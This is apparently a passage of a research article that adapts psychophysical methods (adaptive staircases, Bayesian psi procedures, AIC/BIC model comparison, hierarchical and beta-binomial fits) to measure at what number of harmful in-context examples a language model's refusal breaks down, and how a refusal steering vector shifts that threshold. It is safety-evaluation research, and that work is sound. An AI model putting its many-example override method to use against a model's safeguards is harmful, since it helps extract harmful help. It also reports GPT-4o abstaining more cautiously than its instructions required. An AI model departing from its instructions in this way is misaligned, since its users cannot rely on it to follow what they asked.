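Half of the random answers were right by chance, so λ was 0.20 in the 40% condition, as in the worked example. Fitting a curve didn't remove the bias but reduced it a good deal, even when the fit fixed the lapse rate at zero. An experimenter can therefore use a staircase to decide where to test, then discard the staircase's estimate and fit the four-parameter curve to all of the replies. Lilljebjörn and colleagues also fitted curves to their staircase data.

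### Bayesian methods

A staircase bases each move on the last reply or the last few. Bayesian methods use all of the replies to choose the next trial. The best known is the psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler published in 1999. Applied to refusal, it would work like this:

1. List many possible curves, each with its own threshold and slope, and give each one a starting probability.
2. For every context amount that could come next, work out how the probabilities of the curves would change if the model complied, and how they would change if it refused.
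3. Calculate how much uncertainty would remain in each case, and average the two, weighted by how likely compliance and refusal are.
4. Test the context amount with the lowest average, update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and go back to step 2.

The final estimate is the average of the curves, weighted by their probabilities. The simulations in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* used 948 possible curves, one for each combination of 79 thresholds and 12 slopes.

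The psi method measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities and 0 when the answer is certain. Suppose only two curves are possible and equally likely, with thresholds of 16 and 64 examples and s = 1 for both. At 36 examples, the first curve predicts 88% compliance and the second 12%, so either reply would leave about 0.53 bits of uncertainty. At 144 examples, both curves predict at least 98% compliance, so a trial would leave an average of 0.99 bits. The psi method would therefore test 36 examples.

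*QUEST+* (Watson, 2017) generalises this approach to any number of stimulus dimensions, parameters and possible responses. This would suit steering well, because a single run could vary both the context amount N and the steering strength m, and estimate all four parameters of the joint model. It could also treat gibberish as a third response, alongside compliance and refusal.

The lapse rate λ complicates all of these methods, since a wrong or uncertain value distorts the estimates of the threshold and slope. But Prins points out that a procedure designed to estimate every parameter equally well can waste many trials on a lapse rate that the experimenter doesn't care about.

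Prins's solution, psi-marginal, keeps λ among the unknowns but measures uncertainty only in the parameters of interest. It tests near the ceiling only when that is the best way to learn about the threshold or slope. According to the Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method*, the experimenter can treat any of the four parameters as a target, a nuisance or a fixed value. For a refusal vector, λ should probably be a target.

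How well an adaptive procedure estimates a parameter depends heavily on which parameters it targets. *ALINE* compared its neural network with QUEST+ and psi-marginal on simulated observers. All three estimated the threshold and slope about equally well, but QUEST+ was much worse than the others at estimating the floor and the lapse rate. QUEST+ chooses trials to reduce uncertainty in all four parameters together, and because the threshold and slope are easier to learn, it mostly chose trials that were informative about those two.

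The network also chose trials about ten times faster than the other two. That would matter little here, since generating a reply to a long prompt will usually take longer than choosing the prompt. The network's range of plausible curves is fixed during training, so someone would have to retrain it for a refusal vector whose thresholds or lapse rates fell outside that range.

Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) simulated short experiments of 60 to 120 trials in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*. When the rate of correct answers (the counterpart of compliance here) rose steadily with the stimulus, the Bayesian methods had median biases below 1%, compared with more than 3.5% for testing at fixed stimulus levels. Psi-marginal did about as well with 60 trials as the original psi method did with 120. Some of the bias with fixed levels arose because the fits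 assumed a lapse rate of 1.75% when the true rate varied from 0.5% to 3.5%. A steered model's lapse rate might be far higher than these.

Their most important result for steering is that every method failed when it assumed the curve only rises but the observer's curve rose and then fell, with median biases above 4,000%. Versions that allowed for a fall brought the bias below 5%. For psi-marginal with 120 trials, the extra flexibility had no downside when the true curve only rose.

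Compliance could fall at long context lengths if, for example, strong steering and a very long prompt together made the model write nonsense. A staircase on the falling side would move away from the threshold, since each refusal would add context and make another refusal more likely. Levitt lists a steadily rising curve as the only assumption a staircase requires. Before relying on a staircase, an experimenter should run a few trials at widely spaced context lengths to check that compliance doesn't fall.

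### Adapting the procedure to a model

Each trial should use a new harmful request and a new random selection of harmful examples in a random order. Otherwise, the staircase might only repeat an earlier trial when it returns to the same amount of context, and the threshold might apply to just one ordering of the examples.

Placing trials well can't remove differences between sets of prompts. In Rinderknecht and colleagues' study of wrist position, simulations in which each person's curve stayed the same predicted a reliability of 0.77 between sessions, but the measured reliability was 0.21. They attributed the gap to changes in each person's curve between sessions, and estimated that even an ideal procedure would have raised reliability only to 0.55. A model's parameters don't change between sessions, but its curve may still depend on which requests and examples the experimenter collected.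 Repeating the measurement with a separate collection would show how much the curve depends on them.

Experimenters testing people often interleave several staircases so that participants can't guess what comes next. A model that receives each request in a fresh prompt can't anticipate the next one, but interleaving steering strengths is still useful. You can then test each request at every strength in turn, so a run of unusually easy requests doesn't make one strength look worse. If an outside company hosts the judge model and updates it during the experiment, the change will affect all strengths about equally.

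Manning and colleagues mixed 16 very easy "catch trials" into each test to measure lapses. Similarly, trials at the largest context amount can measure λ here, and trials with no harmful examples can give an upper estimate of the floor. Sixteen trials would be too few for a precise estimate, because the margin of error would be about plus or minus 20 percentage points if λ is 0.20.

Context also has to be added in whole examples. At 14 examples, a step of 0.1 on the square-root scale is less than one example, so rounding may leave the context unchanged. *Rapid Estimation of Gustatory Sensitivity Thresholds with SIAM and QUEST* dealt with a similar problem in taste testing, where only certain concentrations had been prepared, by using the one closest to the level QUEST proposed. A test of context can likewise use the nearest whole number of examples, as long as the final fit uses the number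 actually tested.

Kaernbach describes a variant of the weighted staircase that uses chance to avoid fractional steps. For a 10% target, the experimenter would remove one step of context after every compliance and add one step after a refusal with probability 1/9. The balance point is the same, but the randomness makes the procedure slightly less efficient.

Unlike a faint tone, a larger stimulus costs more here. If each example is 150 tokens long, these are the approximate costs of matching 100 trials at a threshold of 36 examples, with s = 1 and no floor or lapses:

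| Design | Trials | Tokens of harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| All trials at the threshold (ideal) | 100 | 540,000 |
| Staircase with steps of 1, once it has settled | 126 | 700,000 |
| Seven fixed levels | 350 | 2,700,000 |

The fixed levels take about three times as many trials as the staircase and nearly four times as many tokens, because the levels above the threshold use the most tokens per trial. A Bayesian method could account for this by choosing the trial that removes the most uncertainty per token. It would then test slightly below the threshold, because a trial with 25 examples is 79% as informative as one with 36 but has only 69% as many example tokens.

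An experimenter can avoid some of this computation by reusing the key-value cache, the intermediate results a model stores for each token as it reads a prompt. The cache works for any other prompt that starts with the same text, so the model could process one block of 36 examples once and then answer five different requests. For 100 replies, this cuts the computation needed to process examples by about four fifths. However, replies that share a block are no longer independent. If their correlation is 0.2, the 100 replies provide as much information as about 56 independent ones, so the experimenter still gets over half the information with about a fifth of the example processing.

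The stored results can't generally be reused across steering strengths. Adding the refusal vector at every token, as in Lowet and Kurzeja's experiments, changes the activations of the whole context in all later layers. The results stored at m = 1 are therefore wrong for m = 2, and the model has to run those layers again on the context. Brief steering of the kind Zhu and Zhu tested doesn't have this problem, because the vector is first added at the last token of the prompt.

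### When token probabilities are enough

A staircase is useful because a single yes-or-no response gives little information. If the experimenter can read the probability of compliance directly, a staircase is unnecessary.

When the reply is a single word, as in Bigelow and colleagues' persona experiment, the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" give the exact log-odds for a given prompt. If the log-odds are −2 at 16 examples and +2 at 64, a straight line plotted against the square root of the number of examples crosses zero at 36 examples. A third reading at 36 would check this estimate. The experimenter still has to average over different requests and examples, but not over random variation in individual replies.

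Outsiders often can't see these probabilities for commercial models, but this is rarely a problem in steering experiments because anyone who can add a vector to a model's activations can normally read its output probabilities too.

Harmful help is usually a long reply with no fixed wording, so finding its exact probability would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible harmful answer. The first token's probability is easy to read but, as explained earlier, can be misleading. Token probabilities are therefore enough when the harmful outcome is a specific word or phrase, but an adaptive procedure is still worthwhile when a judge has to read the whole reply.

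### Rare failures

The methods above work best where compliance is fairly common, but developers may need to know about failures that happen once in thousands of requests. It might help to choose the requests adaptively as well as the context amounts.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, borrowed a method from educational testing, where a computer gives each student questions suited to their ability. They modelled the probability that a model responds safely to a prompt as

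P(safe) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is how safe the model is, b is how difficult the prompt is, and a is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. (These are not the a and b of the joint model.) This is a psychometric curve with prompt difficulty in place of the amount of context. Each prompt provides information a²P(1 − P), so the procedure tends to select prompts that separate models sharply and that the current model has a roughly even chance of handling safely.

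The tests covered six safety benchmarks and used the responses of 29 to 82 models. Wherever the full benchmark's ranking of models could be reproduced with a correlation above 0.90, adaptive selection cut the number of prompts by at least 80%. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, the reduction was up to 99.9%. The method also separated models with nearly identical scores. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet their estimated values of θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

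This method could rank refusal vectors with few trials if each steering strength were treated as a separate model. But a ranking doesn't measure how often a model fails. The procedure picks prompts that are difficult for the model, so the model fails on them much more often than on the full set. The procedure also needs an initial set of responses from many models to estimate how difficult each prompt is.

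An experimenter can estimate a rare failure rate by measuring the failure under conditions that make it common, then extrapolating. In the joint model with b = −4, k = 1, δ = 0.5 and a = 2, the log-odds of compliance with 4 examples and a steering strength of 3 are −8, so the true rate is about 1 in 3,000. A direct test of 400 requests would find no compliance 87% of the time.

The experimenter could instead give 200 requests to the unsteered model and 200 to a model with the vector subtracted (m = −1), keeping the 4 examples. The true compliance rates are 12% and 50%, both easy to measure. Extending the line through the two log-odds to m = 3 gives an estimate of the compliance rate there, with a 95% interval from about 0.005% to 0.2%. This interval is wide, but the direct test would usually give only an upper limit of about 0.7%.

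A related approach blends the model's next-token scores with those of a copy that has had its refusals removed. The experimenter measures how often the blend complies at several mixtures where compliance is common, then extrapolates to the original model. This can miss failures typical of the original but not of the copy. For example, if the copy always gives one kind of harmful answer, the experimenter learns little from the blends about how often the original would give a different kind.

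Both kinds of extrapolation depend on the trend continuing where there is almost no data. If the effect of steering levels off at m = 2, the log-odds at m = 3 would be −6 instead of −8, and the true rate would be 0.25%, more than seven times the straight-line estimate. More trials at m = −1 and m = 0 would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

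## How can rival models of the curve be told apart?

An extrapolation depends on which curve the researcher fits, and several curves can fit the same compliance rates closely. The methods for choosing between them come from statistics and psychophysics. The language-model studies described here that used these methods examined decisions to act or to leave a question unanswered, so they apply to refusal only by analogy.

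### The rivals

| Model | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| No floor or lapse rate | Compliance approaches 0% at one end of the curve and 100% at the other |
| Floor and lapse rate | Compliance levels off short of 0% and 100% |
| Power scale for context | Each doubling of the examples adds more to the log-odds than the last one did |
| Log scale for context | Each doubling adds the same amount |
| Steering shifts the threshold | Steering lowers the log-odds equally at every context amount |
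| Steering weakens each example | Steering has no effect without examples, and a growing effect as examples are added |
| Steering raises the lapse rate | The ceiling falls, but the underlying threshold and slope stay the same |
| Step instead of a smooth curve | Compliance is flat on either side of a sudden jump |

A higher lapse rate is easy to confuse with a weaker effect of each example. Suppose that compliance without steering is 12% at 16 examples, 50% at 36, 88% at 64 and 98% at 100, and that a vector raises the lapse rate from 0 to 0.5, which halves compliance at all four lengths. The raw log-odds of compliance fall by 0.8 at 16 examples, 1.1 at 36, 2.2 at 64 and 4.0 at 100. The drop grows with context, as it also would if the vector weakened each example. Only longer contexts would distinguish the two explanations. Compliance would stay at 50% if the lapse rate had risen, but would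 climb towards 100% if each example had less effect.

It can be even harder to tell a power scale from a log scale. For example, if one curve has log-odds of √N − 6, and another has log-odds that are linear in log N and matches the first at 16 and 64 examples, their compliance rates never differ by more than 9 percentage points. Varying the steering strength helps because the two scales predict different thresholds. If each unit of steering lowers the log-odds by the same amount, and the thresholds at strengths 0 and 1 are 16 and 36 examples, the next two thresholds should be 64 and 100 on the square-root scale, but 81 and 182 on the log scale.

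*Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination* compared scales in this way for people judging durations. Across 45 curves from 26 observers, a log scale usually fitted better than a linear one, but not always, so a single curve would have been a poor basis for choosing between them.

### Does the model fit at all?

The usual measure of misfit is the deviance, which is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a saturated model and the fitted model. The saturated model gives each tested condition its own compliance rate, so it matches the data exactly. In the earlier case, 8 of 10 requests succeeded at 144 examples. A curve with a lapse rate of 0.20 predicts 80% there, so that condition adds almost nothing to the deviance, compared with about 14 for the same curve without lapses.

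Simulation can show whether a fitted curve's deviance is too high. *Sensory Percepts Elicited by Chronic Macro-Sieve Electrode Stimulation of the Rat Sciatic* generated 10,000 artificial datasets from each fitted curve, and rejected the curve if the real deviance was higher than in 97.5% of them. The experimenters then improved poor fits by removing stimulus levels that looked like outliers. Safety evaluators shouldn't copy that step, because an amount of context at which the model complies far more often than the curve predicts might be the most important result in the experiment.

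A model can also pass this test while one of its assumptions is false. Prins and Kingdom (2018), in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, give an invented example with two conditions. A model with the same slope in both conditions passed the overall test (p = 0.26). But when they compared it with a model that allowed two slopes, the two-slope model fitted significantly better (p = 0.016). The overall test checks many assumptions at once, so a single false one has less effect on the result.

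A likelihood-ratio test directly compares two nested models, meaning that the smaller model is a special case of the larger one. The larger model always fits at least as well, so the test checks whether it fits better by more than chance would explain. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood. If the smaller model is true and there are plenty of data, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter.

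With few trials, it's safer to simulate data from the smaller model and see how large the statistic gets by chance. Simulation is also safer for testing whether the lapse rate is zero. Zero is the lowest value the rate can take, which makes the standard chi-squared p-value about twice as large as it should be.

### A close call

Suppose a researcher has compliance data for 725 combinations of context amount and steering strength (25 amounts at each of 29 strengths). The joint model has four parameters. A rival adds a fifth, which lets the weight of context change with the steering strength. These are the invented results:

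| | Four parameters | Five parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −512 | −510.5 |
| AIC | 1,032 | 1,031 |
| BIC | 1,050.3 | 1,053.9 |

AIC (Akaike's information criterion) is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. BIC (the Bayesian information criterion) replaces the first term with the number of parameters times ln n, where n is the number of observations, here 725. Lower values are better for both. The larger model's AIC is lower by 1, but its BIC is higher by about 3.6. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood, 2 × 1.5 = 3, which gives p = 0.08.

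These results differ because, with one extra parameter, the three methods compare the same statistic, 3, with different cut-offs. The cut-off is 2 for AIC, 3.84 for a likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level, and 6.59 for BIC. AIC is lenient because it is designed to pick the model that will best predict new data of the same kind, while BIC is designed to pick the model that is more probable given the data. A BIC difference of 3.6 corresponds to odds of roughly 6 to 1, if the two models were equally plausible beforehand.

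The researcher should conclude that the data don't settle whether steering changes the weight of context. They shouldn't claim an interaction because AIC is lower, or additivity because p is above 0.05. It would be better to report the estimated size of the interaction with a confidence interval, and how much the two models' predictions differ where it matters, which is probably at long contexts and strong steering. If the predictions differ a lot there, that's where to run more trials.

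The BIC result also depends on what counts as an observation, which isn't obvious. If each of the 725 combinations contains 100 replies and n counts replies, the smaller model's BIC is better by 8.2 instead of 3.6. If the replies all come from the same 100 requests and n counts requests, it is better by 1.6.

AIC and BIC can also disagree on real data. When Pisupati and colleagues compared curves with and without lapses, AIC rejected the curve without lapses for all 17 rats, but BIC did so for only 15. Allowing a separate lapse rate in each condition gave the best AIC for every rat and the best BIC for 13. The criteria mostly agreed, so it would be reasonable to accept the result.

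The researcher should choose the comparison and the criterion before seeing the results. Prins and Kingdom count 27 nested pairs among nine models of a two-condition experiment. If all the smaller models were true, someone who tested every pair at the 5% level would expect one or two false alarms. One simple correction is to multiply each p-value by the number of tests.

### Choosing between explanations of abstention

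*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) uses these methods to study when a language model declines to answer a question. The models declined because their confidence was low, not because the question was harmful, but declining, like refusal, is a yes/no decision.

They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers and recorded its confidence in the answer it chose. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose for 57% of them. They fitted logistic curves to predict these abstentions from different measurements.

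| Predictor | AIC |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 1,227 |
| Difficulty of the question | 1,347 |
| How easily relevant information could be retrieved | 1,366 |
| Content and wording of the question | 1,368 |

None of these four models is a special case of another, so a likelihood-ratio test can't compare them, but AIC can. The confidence model had the lowest AIC, by about 119. It is nested in the model with both confidence and difficulty, and the effect of adding difficulty was borderline (p = 0.053). On the fitted curve, abstention was 50% at about 77% confidence. The curve was shallow, with the log-odds of abstaining changing by 1 for every 20 points of confidence.

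Confidence was clearly the best of these predictors, but it improved the log-likelihood by only about 11% over a model that predicts the same abstention rate for every question. AIC ranks only the models being compared, so the best of them can still fail to explain most of the variation in the data.

In another test, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a stated level, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Adding measured confidence to a model that contained only the stated level lowered AIC by 1,953. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated level was about 46%, so it was much more cautious than its instructions required. They note that they used each question at every level, which may have made their standard errors too small. This hardly matters when the AIC difference is 1,953, but it could easily change the conclusion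 when the difference is 1, as in the invented comparison.

They also steered a different model, Gemma 3 27B, with a vector for confidence. It abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest towards high confidence. They fitted abstention curves with and without steering, and attributed about 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in the curve relating confidence to abstention. So a vector built to change one input to a decision may also change the decision rule somewhat. A refusal vector might do the same, and a curve model that allows only a threshold shift would miss it.

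### What the held-out data test

Cross-validation is more direct. The researcher fits each model to part of the data and scores its predictions on the rest. A parameter that only captures noise in the first part tends to make those predictions worse. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* gives the extreme case of a model with one parameter for every choice a person made, which fits those choices perfectly but can't predict any others.

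The result of testing curves on held-out data depends on which data the researcher holds out. Random replies are the easiest to predict, because the researcher has usually fitted the curve to other replies to the same requests under nearly the same conditions. To learn whether a curve applies to new harmful requests, the researcher has to hold out every reply to some requests.

Bigelow and colleagues held out steering strengths, which tests whether the model can predict the effect of a new strength. Their high correlations are therefore not evidence about new context lengths. Holding out the strongest steering is a harder test than holding out a strength close to others in the data, because it would show whether the effect levels off.

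Predicting the effect of new combinations of context and steering is probably the hardest test. The researcher could fit the model to every context amount without steering and to every steering strength without examples, then predict compliance when both are present. A false assumption about how the two combine would show up as errors in those predictions.

In their study of when models decide to act, Dong and colleagues used cross-validation to compare a logistic curve with a step. They divided the questions into five groups, keeping all questions about the same situation together, and predicted the answers in each group from the other four. The step model had two "Yes" rates, one for each side of the jump. In the 21 models with the best-determined curves, the logistic beat the step by a median log-likelihood of 0.010 per question, making each answer about 1% more probable. The advantage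 was reliable in only three of them.

The 0.010 per question adds up to about 19 over all 1,880 questions. That would be overwhelming evidence for the logistic curve if the answers were independent. But the questions came from only 180 situations, and Dong and colleagues treated each situation as a single unit when calculating their intervals.

The median "Yes" rates show why a step did so well:

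| Evidence for acting | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" rate | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

Nearly all of the rise comes between −1 and 0. A step there fitted best in 20 of the 21 models, but Dong and colleagues chose its location after looking at the same curves, which gave it an advantage. In nine of the models, the fitted logistic crossed one half somewhere even though the measured "Yes" rate never reached it.

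A steered model could produce the same problem. If compliance jumped from 5% to 40% at 30 examples and then stayed there, a logistic curve with no lapse rate would put the threshold well beyond 30, where compliance is flat. Plotting the raw rates would reveal the mistake.

### Pooled requests

A smooth curve for a set of requests doesn't mean that the model changes smoothly on any one of them. Suppose that compliance with each request follows a cumulative normal curve, which is very similar to a logistic. Its spread (standard deviation) is 1 on the square-root scale, and the thresholds of different requests are normally distributed around 36 examples with a spread of 2. Pooling all the requests gives another cumulative normal curve, with a spread of

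√(1² + 2²) = 2.24

The pooled curve is less than half as steep as the curve for each request. Compliance rises from 10% to 90% between about 22 and 53 examples for a request with the average threshold, and between about 10 and 79 for the pooled set. Even if the override were sudden for every request, with a spread of 0, the pooled curve would still be smooth, with a spread of 2.

Pooling can also create a false effect of steering. If a steering vector protects some requests much better than others, it might widen the spread of thresholds from 2 to 3. The pooled spread would then rise from 2.24 to 3.16, and the vector would seem to make the override more gradual even though each request's slope hadn't changed.

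Psychologists have long known about this problem. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* describes how people may discover a rule suddenly but at different times, so that their average performance rises gradually. *Slow or sudden* makes the same point about animals and traces warnings against averaging back to the 1930s.

Averaging can change the type of curve as well as its steepness. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* compared exponential and power-law curves for forgetting in the sense of balance. The power law's average error was 31% larger than the exponential's when the curves were fitted to each person separately, but the two fit about equally well when all 921 data points were pooled. The diminishing returns in the joint model could also be an effect of averaging. If some requests have much higher thresholds than others, the pooled log-odds could rise more and more slowly even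 if every example counted equally for each request.

A hierarchical model addresses this by giving each request its own threshold and assuming the thresholds come from a common distribution. It estimates the average threshold, how much thresholds vary between requests, and the slope of the curve within requests. Estimates for requests with few replies also draw on data from the other requests. *Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions* (Mezzetti, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses such models to separate uncertainty within participants from uncertainty between them. For steering, requests would take the place of participants.

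An experimenter can distinguish gradual from sudden overrides only if they test each request several times, at different context amounts. With one reply per request, the same pooled curve could come from gradual overrides at similar thresholds or from sudden overrides at widely scattered thresholds. An adaptive procedure that uses a new request on every trial can therefore find the threshold for the set, but not the slope for a typical request.

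### Replies that vary too much

Pooling can also make the data look more precise than they are. If 100 independent replies each have a 50% chance of complying, the number of compliant replies has a standard deviation of 5. Replies that share a request or a set of examples are correlated, so this number varies more, which is called overdispersion. With a correlation of 0.05 between every pair of replies, the standard deviation rises to about 12.

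The beta-binomial model allows for this by letting the compliance rate at each context amount vary around the curve according to a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. One additional parameter sets how much the rate varies. *Audiovisual adaptation is expressed in spatial and decisional codes* used this model for people judging where a sound came from. To get reliable estimates for each person, it also assumed the same slope and lapse rate in every condition. Making that assumption in a steering study would rule out testing whether steering changes either one.

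Ignoring overdispersion can make a weak preference between curves look overwhelming. *Shape and rate of movement of the invasion front of Xylella fastidiosa* compared curves for how a plant disease in southern Italy becomes less common with distance. For the 2017 data, assuming independent observations, AIC was 4,673 for an exponential curve and 4,442 for a logistic one, a gap that would normally settle the choice in favor of the logistic curve. With the beta-binomial model, which allows for overdispersion, AIC was 334 for both.

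Suppose the counts in the invented comparison of 725 combinations had twice the variance that independent replies would produce. A common rough correction divides the likelihood-ratio statistic by 2, which lowers it from 3 to 1.5. The p-value then rises from 0.08 to 0.22, and the larger model no longer has the lower AIC.

Overdispersion isn't always a problem. In *Self–other discrimination in face recognition depending on personal familiarity*, the estimated overdispersion was practically zero for every participant. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* reports simulations in which letting each person's threshold vary from trial to trial only slightly affected the uncertainty estimates. The simulation result is less reassuring for steering, because an unusually easy request affects every reply to it, whereas variation that is independent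 on every trial doesn't make replies succeed or fail together.

### Recovering known answers

Before trusting a fitted parameter, a researcher can check that the method recovers known values. *Ten simple rules* describes how to simulate data from the model with chosen parameter values, fit the model to the simulated data, and compare the estimates with the chosen values. It recommends plotting the two against each other, because a method may work for some values and fail for others. If the estimates of two parameters are correlated although their true values weren't, the fit is offsetting errors in one with errors in the other.

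The joint model is likely to have this problem with k and δ, the weight of context and its diminishing returns. These two sets of values give almost the same log-odds from 16 to 64 examples without steering:

| | 16 examples | 36 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = −6, k = 1, δ = 0.5 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| b = −5.08, k = 0.58, δ = 0.4 | −2 | −0.07 | 2 |

An experimenter who tested only this range could report that a vector had cut the weight of each example by 40% when only noise in the estimates had changed. The threshold would be nearly right in both cases. Testing a wider range of context amounts would help, as would fixing δ at the same value for all steering strengths, if it is reasonable to assume that δ doesn't vary with strength.

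More trials usually improve parameter recovery, but some parameters need more trials than others. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, the true and recovered values of all six parameters correlated above 0.97 with 25,000 simulated trials per participant. With 200 trials, the correlation was 0.85 for one parameter and above 0.98 for the other five.

Simulations can also test whether errors in the stimulus scale bias the estimates. Dong and colleagues simulated models with a known criterion, then altered some of the evidence scores to imitate mistakes in labelling the tools. Depending on the amount of error, a criterion of 0 was estimated at −0.21 to −0.44, and one of +2.5 at +2.28 to +2.41. Labelling errors therefore shifted the estimates slightly towards acting, so they couldn't explain why most models appeared biased against it.

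The same approach can check whether an experiment identifies the right model. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* generated 120 datasets from each of two models and used BIC to choose between them. BIC picked the correct model for 104 of the datasets from one model and 101 from the other, so it was wrong about one time in seven, even though one of the candidates was exactly true. Real behaviour is rarely that simple, and *Ten simple rules* warns that successful recovery is a best case.

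For a refusal vector, the researcher could simulate data with a shifted threshold, weaker examples or a higher lapse rate at the planned amounts of context, then fit all three models to each dataset. If the weaker-examples model often fit best when the data were simulated with a higher lapse rate, the experiment would need longer contexts. The researcher can run these simulations and redesign the experiment before paying for any replies from the language model.

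## Does adding the two influences predict their joint effect?

If context and steering each add a separate term to the log-odds of compliance, an experimenter who has measured each one alone can calculate their joint effect. That would save a lot of testing, because there are far more combinations than single settings. The method comes from research on how people combine sight and touch. Researchers have since tried it on models that receive conflicting text and images, but none of the experiments discussed here applied it to a refusal vector.

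### Averaging two estimates

Ernst and Banks (2002) asked four people to judge the height of a ridge, about 55 mm tall, by sight, by touch between finger and thumb, or by both. Each sense gives an estimate with some random error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the most precise combined estimate is an average that weights each sense's estimate by its reliability, which is 1 divided by the square of the error's standard deviation.

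Suppose vision has a spread of 1 mm and touch a spread of 2 mm. Their reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the ridge looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall, the combined estimate is 56.8 mm. Its spread is 1/√1.25, or 0.89 mm, so even the poorer sense improves the estimate a little.

Ernst and Banks first measured sight and touch separately by asking people which of two ridges was taller and fitting psychometric curves to their answers. They added four levels of noise to the picture, which raised the smallest difference people could reliably see from about 4% of the ridge's height to 20%. The smallest difference people could reliably feel was about 8.5%. They then used a 3D display and force-feedback devices to make the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm.

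The single-sense measurements predicted the combined judgements well, with no parameters fitted to the combined trials. People mostly followed vision when the picture was clear and relied more on touch as it got noisier. Their combined judgements were about as precise as the formula predicted.

However, the seen and felt heights never differed by more than 11%, and Ernst and Banks suggest that people might have ignored one sense if the conflict had been larger. A strong refusal vector working against dozens of harmful examples is probably more like a large conflict.

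### Adding evidence for a yes/no answer

Compliance is a choice between two outcomes, so Bayes' rule combines independent evidence about it by adding log-odds, not by averaging as one might for a quantity such as height. The combined estimate can therefore be more extreme than either estimate alone, which is impossible with an average. For example, if two independent clues each favour an answer by 4 to 1, together they favour it by 16 to 1. Starting from even odds, the answer is then 94% probable, whereas averaging would give 80%.

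Reliability still matters because it determines how much evidence each source supplies. Suppose the ridge is either 54 or 56 mm tall, with equal chances, and vision and touch both give a reading of 56 mm. With the spreads above, vision adds 2 to the log-odds of 56 mm and touch adds 0.5. The total of 2.5 corresponds to a 92% probability that the ridge is 56 mm tall, compared with 88% from vision alone and 62% from touch alone.

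The sum is correct only if the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, an error in one source gives no information about errors in the other. For example, two newspapers that each sent a reporter to an event provide two pieces of evidence, but if one copied its story from the other, adding them would count the same evidence twice.

### How raw rates create a false interaction

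Effects that add in log-odds don't add in percentage points. The next table uses the joint model with b = −4, k = 1, δ = 0.5 and a = 2, so steering at m = 1 always lowers the log-odds by 2.

| Harmful examples | Compliance without steering | Compliance at m = 1 | Drop in percentage points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.25% | 1.6 | 2 |
| 25 | 73% | 27% | 46 | 2 |
| 36 | 88% | 50% | 38 | 2 |
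| 64 | 98% | 88% | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 | 2 |

The effect of steering in the model is constant, but it appears to interact with context when measured in percentage points or as the share of compliant replies prevented. In percentage points, steering appears to do almost nothing without context, work very well with 36 examples, and do almost nothing again with 100. The share of compliant replies that it prevents falls steadily from 86% with no examples to 43% with 36 and under 2% with 100.

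The choice of scale also changes the prediction. With 36 examples and no steering, compliance is 88%. Without examples, steering lowers compliance by 1.6 points, so adding percentage points predicts about 87% for the combination. Adding log-odds predicts 50%, which is correct in this model.

Raw rates can hide a real interaction too. If steering lowers compliance from 12% to 2% in a short context and from 50% to 40% in a long one, the drop is 10 percentage points in both. In log-odds, the drop is 1.9 in the short context but only 0.4 in the long one, so the vector has lost most of its effect.

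### Conflicting text and images

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) is the most thorough test of the additive rule in language models. It tested models that accept both text and images on 2,765 questions with contradictory evidence. In one, a passage described the sky as grey, a photograph showed it as blue, and the question asked what colour it was. The models were choosing between two sources of information, not deciding whether to refuse a request, so the results apply to refusal only by analogy.

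They weakened the text by replacing some or all of its words with random ones, and the image by blurring it. Each source had six levels, including an undamaged one, which made 36 combinations. For every combination they read the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's answer from the model's output probabilities. They took the same reading with the question alone, with only the text added, and with only the image added. Subtracting the question-only log-odds from the other two gave the evidence that each source supplied by itself, E1 for text and E2 for the image. Their rule for the two together is

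log-odds = prior + w1·E1 + w2·E2

The prior is the model's preference when it has only the question. If both weights are 1, this is Bayes' rule for conditionally independent sources. Barua and colleagues instead fitted the two weights separately for each model and each of three sets of questions. They used the 11 combinations in which at most one source was degraded to fit the weights, then predicted results on held-out questions for the 25 combinations in which both were degraded.

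The table compares this rule with three others. R² is the share of the variation in the log-odds that the predictions account for, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Model | More confident source only | Sum without weights | Sum with fitted weights | Fitted weights and interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.852 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.452 | 0.477 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
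| Gemma3-4B | 0.472 | 0.504 | 0.692 | 0.690 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.592 | 0.625 | 0.860 | 0.860 |

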